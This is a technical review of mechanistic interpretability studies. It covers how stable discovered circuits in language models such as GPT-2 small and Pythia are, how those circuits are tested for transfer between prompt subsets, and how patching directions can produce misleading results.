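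Changing the method can matter more than changing the prompts. When the researchers varied the settings and the data together on the year-comparison task, 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but fewer than ten appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Making the search more stable

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which means that two circuits of equal size share about nine in ten edges. Repeating the search also shows how often each edge appears, so a researcher can separate the core edges from the borderline ones. Even a stable circuit may not hold for prompts from outside the original dataset.

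A better scoring formula can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG gradually changes the input from one prompt to the other, then scores each edge by multiplying the total change in its activity by the average gradient. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes conductance, which multiplies the change in activity at each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose an edge's activity rises by 3 in the first step, when the gradient is 2, and by 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 4 × 1 = 4, while conductance gives it 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. The conductance score is higher because most of the change in activity happened while it was affecting the output.

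Wu and colleagues prove that if the contributions of several branches simply add up, the branch whose removal would change the output more always scores higher under conductance, which isn't always true under EAP-IG. This result about ranking doesn't guarantee that the circuit will stay the same on new prompts. The evidence for stability comes from experiments on four models, in which Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. The Jaccard index was generally higher with conductance than with EAP-IG, or about the same. They ran this comparison separately for each template because they had found that circuits change with the template.

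Certified Circuits, the method of Anani and colleagues, keeps only the components found in nearly every one of 1,000 random subsets of the data. It provides a guarantee about the circuit itself, at a confidence level of 99.9%. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for indirect objects matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges. On a harder version of the task with shifted prompts, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit. The procedure takes about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

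The guarantee often covers few changes. With the default settings for the image experiments, it covers a change to just one example. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by their formula, covering 59 requires deleting about 99% of the data in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. They also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

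### Stable, better than random and still wrong

A finding is unlikely to be due to chance if it stays significant after correction for multiple tests, exceeds a suitable null and reappears with new prompts. Its explanation can still be wrong, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows.

Suppose a network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher disables B by setting it to 0, A alone reproduces the output for both inputs, and B does the same when A is disabled. Each part is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit, and no sample of inputs, however large, can distinguish between them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because they are the same size. A researcher who found A first could report a stable and perfectly faithful circuit, but would be wrong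 to say that the network relies on A alone.

A different intervention reveals the mistake. If the researcher gives the network an input of 0 but sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, while an explanation with only A predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only B in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. This test is easy to find because the whole network is visible. In a large model, a second route may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

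## Does the model really use a different mechanism on the subset?

When Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about the objects in a list of eight boxes, the circuits they found for the first and eighth objects were the same size, but about 42% of the edges in each were missing from the other. This difference may not mean that the model uses different mechanisms at the start and end of the list.

A search can return different circuits for two subsets of prompts even when the model uses the same mechanism on both. To test whether the mechanism differs, researchers have to compare the subsets directly, as medicine's interaction test does with subgroups of patients, by running each circuit on the other subset's prompts.

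### Why circuits that look different can do the same job

ACDC, a widely used search method, starts with the whole model and tests its edges one at a time. It deletes an edge if replacing that edge's activity with activity from another prompt barely changes the output. If a model has two interchangeable routes to the answer, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Two searches of the same model on the same prompts can therefore return circuits with no edges in common if they test the edges in a different order.

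Real models have redundant components, such as the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates these to the Hydra effect, in which another component takes over when researchers disable an important head or layer. This redundancy lets the model give the same answers while the circuit varies. If a main head and its backup have nearly equal effects, a slight change in the prompts can change which one the circuit search keeps.

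Chen and colleagues tested how different two circuits for the same task can be. They found a circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of those sizes. Both circuits came from the same task and the same model, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the model treats two kinds of prompt differently.

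Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally, and that backups, which act only after damage, don't explain their result. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a search that can choose any edges might find a small network that solves the task in isolation even if the full model doesn't rely on it. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, although nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 edges shared by the two circuits were essential, or the rest of the network interfered with the second circuit.

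How much circuits overlap also depends on which units the researcher counts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks and five models, once using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once using single neurons inside the MLP blocks. With whole components, typically 89% of a prompt's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. With neurons, the figure was 4%. So a researcher could describe the same model as using one mechanism for the whole task or a different one for almost every prompt.

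The search method also made a large difference. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the resulting component circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 when they used one method, EAP-IG, on two different tasks. High overlap doesn't prove that tasks share a mechanism either. Disabling another task's component circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the model may need for nearly everything.

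### The transfer test

To score a transfer test, let C_i be the circuit found on subset i, C_j the circuit found on subset j, and D_j a set of new prompts from subset j. Rai and colleagues define the shortfall of circuit i on subset j as

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same prompts, so a subset on which every circuit scores badly doesn't produce a shortfall. Suppose a circuit from template A scores 0.90 on A and 0.70 on B. This looks like a failure, but if the circuit found on B itself scores only 0.72 there, the shortfall is 0.02 and there is nothing to explain. If B's own circuit scores 0.95, the shortfall is 0.25.

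The researcher then has to decide how large a shortfall could arise by chance. Rai and colleagues estimate a noise floor for each subset from its 200 test prompts. They draw two samples of 200 from these prompts, allowing repeats, and record how much the score of the subset's own circuit differs between the two samples. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. They count transfer from i to j as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two subsets' floors.

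The typical floor was 0.056, but it ranged from 0.013 on an arithmetic task to 0.219 on some of the box questions. It reached about 1.22 in one case because the full model and the empty circuit had almost the same logit difference, so calculating faithfulness meant dividing by a number close to zero. Rai and colleagues left out the one comparison this affected.

This floor accounts for luck in choosing the test prompts but not in searching for the circuit. A second search on subset j might have returned a better or worse circuit, and the resampling experiments of Méloux and colleagues suggest that search results can vary a lot. To get a stricter floor, one could find two circuits on separate samples of subset j and measure how much worse one does than the other on the same test prompts.

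The circuit found on each subset can be tested on the other, so there are three possible outcomes: both circuits transfer, only one does, or neither does. If only one transfers, it may contain everything the other subset needs plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. If neither transfers, that is the best evidence for different mechanisms, provided the full model answers correctly on both subsets.

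### Changing the wording

Rephrasing the prompts produces some of the most striking differences between circuits. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates. They scored every edge separately for each prompt and kept the highest-scoring edges as that prompt's circuit. They chose a circuit size at which the circuits' behaviour was, on average, within 20% of the full model's.

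Wu and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years depended on the template, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

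An unstable search can't easily explain the two groups, because instability would also lower the overlap within each group. The template clearly affects which edges matter most. But the main experiment measured only overlap, so we don't know whether circuits from one group would work on the other. Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one prompt and used it to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead. We can't tell from this one case how often such failures happen.

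Wu and colleagues interpret the low overlap as evidence that models use redundant algorithms for a single task, and they doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers every phrasing. They also tested whether training a model with most of its weights at zero would make it reuse one circuit. The overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so each part of the sparse models may simply be used for more tasks.

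*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces which earlier components cause each attention head to attend where it does, and through which directions in the model's activity. The researchers call these directions signals, and they compare circuits by their signals as well as their edges. In GPT-2 small, the indirect object circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, with no clear subdivisions by wording. In Pythia-160M, the clusters were smaller and followed the wording rather than the order of the names.

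Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, took part in both clusters but received very different signals in each, so a comparison of heads alone would have missed the difference. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9 used this mark to find the name. When the indirect object came first, that mark would have picked out the wrong person, so the head relied on more general cues about parallel and repeated elements.

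The researchers also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components in every language, but the signals were often specific to one language. Circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Languages with similar grammar had more similar circuits (grammatical distance and circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83, but from only six pairs of languages).

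So a model can use the same heads for different computations, or different edges for the same computation. The account of head 9 is tentative, because a language model wrote the signal descriptions and the researchers call these interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Changing how common the words are

Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern fixed and changed only the words. In their copying task, the model saw five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and had to continue with the sixth. They sorted the words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data, and added a fifth condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

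| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuit overlap, measured by the average Jaccard index, was reliably lower between word-frequency bands than within them in every model, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC kept. But using a circuit on another band's words lowered its accuracy by at most three percentage points. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only about half their edges and still worked almost equally well on each other's words. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation.

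They also looked for a core set of edges shared across conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges that appeared in all five did much worse, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If ACDC drops one of several interchangeable edges in each search, few edges will appear in all five circuits, but most of the useful ones will appear in at least three.

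Makou and colleagues checked the inner workings more directly by copying the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into another prompt. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because copying worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example), where the model may already have computed its answer. Copying could then work even if different mechanisms had produced the two answers, as long as both answers were stored in the same format.

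Word frequency had one effect on processing that was not an artefact of the search, since it was already present in the full models. When Makou and colleagues read a provisional prediction from each layer, the models settled on rare words 78% to 90% of the way through the network and on common words 61% to 72% of the way. The researchers don't know why rare words take longer, but the delay didn't stop the circuits from transferring.

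### Could these tests have detected a real difference?

A negative result is informative only if the method can detect a difference when one exists. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt signalled whether a small transformer should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules.

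Before searching for circuits, they checked that the two rules really used different parts. In six of the seven models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse. Makou and colleagues then ran their usual analysis on those six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
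| Circuit accuracy | above 0.99 | 0.58 |

Accuracy here meant choosing between the two rules' answers, so 0.58 is close to guessing. The analysis can detect two separate mechanisms, but the control used tiny models with an extreme difference between the rules, so it doesn't show that the analysis would detect a partial difference in a large model.

Makou and colleagues also report that their main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. They attribute it to their ablation method, which substitutes activity from another prompt, because the advantage nearly vanished when they set the activity to zero instead.

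This explanation is plausible but uncertain. With activity replaced by zeros, the circuits in the three largest models performed so badly that there was little room for any advantage to appear. Makou and colleagues also replaced activity with its average, and report that the advantage was no longer significant. But in those three models, the estimated advantage was larger than before, at about 5 to 7 points, though the estimates were noisier. The data rule out completely separate mechanisms for common and rare words, but not a small difference.

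The averages also obscure how unevenly the circuits transferred. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges and tended to include the other circuits' edges. They are probably right, since the pattern mostly reversed on a second task in which circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. Researchers who compare circuits of different sizes should expect this kind of uneven transfer.

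### Edges or whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on what the researcher leaves active. Suppose a circuit includes three of the forty edges that leave an attention head. Edge-level evaluation keeps only those three active, while source-level evaluation keeps all forty because the head belongs to the circuit. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, which is more lenient.

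Edge-level and source-level evaluation can give very different results. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect and seem to transfer to almost anything, because the edges it adds may include those the second subset needs.

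Source-level evaluation is reasonable if the claim is only about which heads take part, but a successful transfer test at the source level provides little support for a claim that particular connections carry out the behaviour.

### Changing the form of the task

Rai and colleagues made larger changes than Makou and colleagues. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, differing in features such as the number of people in the sentence, the position of the object in question, or whether people had names or labels like "Person X". They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, always with 5% of the model's edges, and ran the transfer test on 136 pairs of variants in three models.

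| Task | Pairs | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The circuit whose faithfulness fell from 0.93 on the first object to 0.27 on the eighth belongs to the second row. Qwen2.5-7B answers at least 96% of the questions correctly at the three positions for which Rai and colleagues report its accuracy, so the circuit's poor score doesn't reflect a general failure of the model. The decline was also gradual, and circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped more and transferred better than circuits for distant ones. This looks more like one mechanism whose parts change along the list than two separate mechanisms.

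Chance in the choice of test prompts can't explain these results. The 136 pairs give 272 directions to test, and if no shortfall were real, about 7 would still exceed the noise floor and count as failures. Rai and colleagues found 100. Unlucky circuit searches could explain more of the failures, since each variant had just one circuit. The totals also depend heavily on which variants the researchers wrote. Three quarters of the pairs come from the box questions, and without those, 15 pairs transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

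Rai and colleagues sorted addition prompts for Llama-3.1-8B into groups by the edges that mattered most for each prompt. The circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but not the other way round. Circuit size can't explain one-way transfers like this, because all the circuits in a model had the same number of edges. A circuit for a harder variant may still include what an easier one needs.

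Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. Makou and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between overlap and transfer within a single model.

### A circuit can transfer and still contain two mechanisms

Successful transfer doesn't necessarily mean that two tasks share a mechanism, as Rai and colleagues showed with a mixed dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and below zero on the box questions, while a circuit for the box questions scored 0.60 on those and 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a circuit on a dataset with equal numbers of addition and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as each task's own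 circuit.

This circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, 15% only in the one for addition, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the faithfulness scores might have concluded that the model adds numbers and looks up objects in the same way.

This doesn't happen with every mixture. Rai and colleagues found the effect in seven of nine pairs of tasks when they used EAP, a cruder version of EAP-IG. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on boxes. Still, a circuit from a varied dataset can pass a transfer test on every part of that dataset because it contains several separate mechanisms.

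One possible remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges mattered most for each, without using the variant labels. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the groups mostly matched the variants. But each group's circuit clearly covered a different variant in only four of those seven pairs, and random grouping produced the same pattern in two. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping. It is more useful for finding where mechanisms might differ than for confirming that they do.

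### When accuracy changes along with the circuit

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared circuits with the model's performance instead of testing transfer. He divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each kind, he measured how much every edge in Gemma-2-2B mattered, then calculated the rank correlation of these scores between kinds. This avoids having to decide which edges belong to the circuit. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation is high.

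The 64 kinds formed about five families when a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as a match. For example, problems with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number. The order of the numbers affected Gemma's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, even though it doesn't affect the sum. Because the families correspond to a difference in behaviour, they are more convincing than they would be if only the edges differed.

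The number of families depends on the threshold, however. It ranged from one at 0.4 to a separate family for every kind of problem as the threshold approached 1. Sun reports the whole range, which is better than choosing one cut point. The link with accuracy could also arise because harder problems both lower accuracy and change which edges matter, without the model switching to a different procedure. Running the circuit for one family on another family's problems would help distinguish these explanations.

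### How far the studies conflict

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates, while Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out one mechanism. The studies changed and measured different things, which may explain why their conclusions seem to disagree.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
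| Wu and colleagues | Wording | Edges | Almost no overlap between two groups of templates |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Name order, wording, language | Edges and signals | Clusters that differ between models |
| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Edges, transfer, internal states | Different edges, nearly full transfer |
| Rai and colleagues | Form of the task | Edges and transfer | Two-way transfer in 43 of 136 pairs |
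| Sun | Number of digits | Rankings of edges, accuracy | About five families |

The studies mostly agree on their most similar tasks. All nine pairs in Rai and colleagues' sequence task, which resembles Makou and colleagues' copying task, transferred in both directions. Models seem to use much the same mechanism for many inputs when they copy a repeated pattern.

Makou and colleagues repeated part of their study on subject-verb agreement, which allows another comparison. When they changed only the frequency of the nouns, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the model, and transferred almost completely. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found almost no overlap between two groups. They used a different model and search method, and they compared circuits for single prompts, which are noisier. Even so, both results could be right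 if a model uses the same mechanism for rare and common nouns but different mechanisms for different sentence structures.

The evidence for a difference is stronger for indirect objects in GPT-2 small because two kinds of experiment support it. Tracing signals through the model separated the two name orders into different clusters. Rai and colleagues made seven comparisons for this task, including one between the same two name orders, and found that none of the seven transferred in both directions, so the circuit for at least one name order doesn't fully work for the other.

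Wu and colleagues treat low overlap as a sign of separate algorithms, but the results of Makou and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues show that low overlap is compatible with the same behaviour and, in the copying task, probably with the same mechanism. For agreement templates in GPT-2 small, it is reasonable to believe that wording changes which edges matter most, but whether the model also follows a different procedure is still open.

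### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test could start with the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small. Researchers would find several circuits for each group, using separate samples of prompts, a fixed number of edges and at least two search methods. They would then run every circuit on both groups with edge-level evaluation. For each group, they would compare the results of a circuit from the other group with those of a second circuit from the same group, to separate differences between templates from ordinary variation between searches.

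Transfer only tests whether a circuit is sufficient on its own. To find out what the full model uses, the researchers would also remove the edges that appear in only one group's circuits and leave everything else active. They would then transplant internal states between matched prompts from the two groups, such as from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject. They would do this at several layers, including early ones, before the model has computed which verb to output.

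| Test | If both groups use one mechanism | If they use two |
|---|---|---|
| Run a circuit from the other group | It does about as well as a second circuit from the same group | It does clearly worse, in both directions |
| Remove edges found only in one group | Both groups suffer about equally, or neither does | Mainly that group suffers |
| Transplant an early state | The verb follows the transplanted subject | The verb follows it within a group but not between groups |

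Backup heads could spoil the second test, because removing a group's edges may have no effect even if the model normally uses them. The researchers would have to look for components whose contribution rises after the removal, then disable those as well. They should also run the whole procedure on a model with two known mechanisms, as Makou and colleagues did, preferably one whose mechanisms share some parts.

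The two groups may well share part of a mechanism, which would put the answer between the two columns. Head 9 in layer 9 seems to copy the name for both orders, with earlier heads directing its attention differently for each order. If agreement works like that, removing late edges should damage both groups of templates, removing early edges should damage only one, and transplants between groups should start to work only at the layer where the two routes meet.

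## Can a mechanism that covers only some inputs be how the model works?

A transfer test can show that a circuit fails on some prompts, but not whether there is any reason to expect the model to process those prompts differently. The equivalent consideration in medicine is biological plausibility, which counts for much more when researchers propose the explanation before they see the result.

For a neural network, an independent reason could come from its architecture, which limits where information can flow, or from its training data, which repeats some facts far more often than others. A reason researchers think of afterwards can still help if it leads to a new prediction that could fail.

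### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer prompts such as "226 - 68 =", using only problems that the models got right. In Llama3-8B they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the answers.

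Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Each neuron that applies raises the logit of the right answer a little, and these increases add up to an answer that no single neuron computes. As a hypothetical example, if the answer is 158, one neuron might raise the logits of numbers from 150 to 180 and another those of numbers ending in 8. Then 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and other neurons have to raise 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

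Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. This is weak evidence by itself, because they had drawn up the types by looking at neurons, and a long enough list of types will fit almost anything. Their knockout experiments are much better evidence. If a group of neurons carries out a rule, removing the group should do more damage on prompts that the rule covers than on prompts that it doesn't. They compared 100 prompts of each kind for each rule, and the prediction held for most rules. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. For each prompt, they also removed neurons from several of the rules that covered it, which did far more damage than removing the same number from rules that didn't.

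Another of their predictions failed. They had suspected that the model gets a problem wrong when too few rules cover it, but the problems it got wrong had more associated neurons, on average, than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

The explanation is about the whole collection of neurons, which covers most of the problems tested, so it can hold even though a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to 40 + 12. The rules also don't seem to be left over from an earlier stage of learning. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version of Pythia-6.9B that Nikankin and colleagues tested from the last five sixths of its training.

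Nikankin and colleagues had no strong reason to expect narrow rules in advance, so their case depends on the knockouts. It also covers only models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they note that a model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### Three ways to look up an answer

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to find the name that goes with "pie". Earlier researchers had concluded that models do this by position. The model identifies the second pair as the one the question is about, then retrieves the name from that pair. Their best evidence came from lists of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested models on lists of 20 groups and found two other mechanisms besides this one.

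The researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. For example, the main prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the other "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the model's internal state at the last word of the other prompt into the main one.

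| What the copied state contains | Predicted answer to the main prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair in question (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

At the beginning and end of the list, the model nearly always followed the position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the model relied more on the name or the pointer, or chose an item close to the right position.

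The architecture offers a reason why a model would learn the pointer, odd as it seems. Information in a transformer of this kind only moves forward, so when the model reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't yet attach "tea" to "Tim". When it is later asked who loves tea, it can't search for a name labelled "tea", so it needs a pointer that it formed earlier. If this is right, the pointer should matter most when the answer comes first in its group, and the lookup by name should matter most when the answer comes last.

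To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores that Gemma-2-2B gave each possible answer:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

Here i is a group's place in the list, and P, L and R are the places that the position, the name and the pointer indicate. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ is greatest around the middle of the list, where the model is least sure of the position. The formula predicted the model's probabilities on combinations it had not been fitted to.

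| Terms in the formula | Match when the answer comes first in its group | Match when it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without the name | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A perfect match scores 1, and giving every answer the same probability scores 0.44 and 0.49 in the two cases. So the architecture correctly predicts where each mechanism is needed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues presented this explanation with their results, without preregistering it, but they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the data because the restriction applies to every model of this kind.

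They also tested whether the copied state contained the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it, since copying either would have the same effect. They changed the other prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word that doesn't occur in the main prompt. When they copied the state from the usual layer, the model didn't answer "cod", which suggests the state contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied it from one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

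The mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks for the two models tested most widely. It could also help explain why the circuits of Rai and colleagues transferred less and less well along a list of boxes. The earlier researchers had found a real mechanism but missed its limits because they used short lists.

### A threshold in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, come closest to the medical ideal of a reason stated in advance. Earlier researchers had found that models handle some kinds of fact in a very simple way. For musicians and their instruments, for instance, one fixed calculation turns the model's representation of nearly any musician into its representation of the right instrument:

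o ≈ W s + b

Here s represents the musician and o the instrument, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. For other relations, such as stars and their constellations, no single calculation works well. Merullo and colleagues expected the difference to depend on how often the two names occur together in the training data, partly because researchers had found something similar in older word representations.

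They counted these co-occurrences for 24 kinds of fact, in GPT-J's training text and in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. They then used W and b to edit the model's representation of, say, Miles Davis, and measured how often the model switched to the intended instrument. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of co-occurrences. It was consistently over 90% when the average number of co-occurrences was above about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training a kind of fact passed the threshold.

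These thresholds aren't sharp. Some relations below the threshold also had a good linear representation, and requiring a success rate other than 90% would have given different thresholds. The frequencies also weren't assigned at random, so something else about common facts could be responsible. Merullo and colleagues did test the link on a second model, GPT-J. They trained a predictor on OLMo and used it to estimate how often a name occurred in GPT-J's training data from the quality of GPT-J's linear representations. The estimate was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's confidence and accuracy. When the predictor was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was smaller, at 49% to 41%.

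Stars and their constellations are an exception. They occur together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked 44% of the time, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. So the model must have some other way to recall these facts, and Merullo and colleagues leave open what it is.

A reason that is sound for one task may not apply to another. Makou and colleagues found that word frequency made almost no difference to how their models copied a word from earlier in the prompt. That makes sense, because a model has to learn a fact from its training data but can copy a word it has rarely seen.

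### How a plausible story can mislead

In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover heads mainly encodes the order of the two names. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these heads, so it would be a natural place to look for the signal. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a direction they found in this block, which seemed to carry the signal, was an illusion because patching it had created the effect it was supposed to reveal.

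They had patched a single direction, not a whole component. Let h_A and h_B be the model's activity on two inputs, and let v be a direction of length 1. If p_A and p_B measure how far each activity extends along v, then patching from A into B gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

This can change the output only if the inputs differ along v and later parts of the network respond to movement along v. A direction that really carries the signal meets both conditions, but so can a mixture of two unrelated directions that each meet only one.

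Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activity (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Now take a direction that mixes the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

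1. The activity is (5, 0, 5) for the input of 5 and (1, 0, 1) for the input of 1.
2. Along v, these measure 5/√2 and 1/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
3. Moving that far along v adds (2, 2, 0), and the patched activity is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The difference came from a unit that has no effect on the output, but it switched on a normally inactive unit, which made the network behave exactly as if v had stored its input.

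An MLP block in a real model has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so its hidden activity can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in the MLP block and in the residual stream just after it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. The table shows how much patching reduced the logit difference between the names. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name.

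| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP block, most of the effect disappears when the part that doesn't affect later components is removed, and patching the whole block slightly favors the right name.

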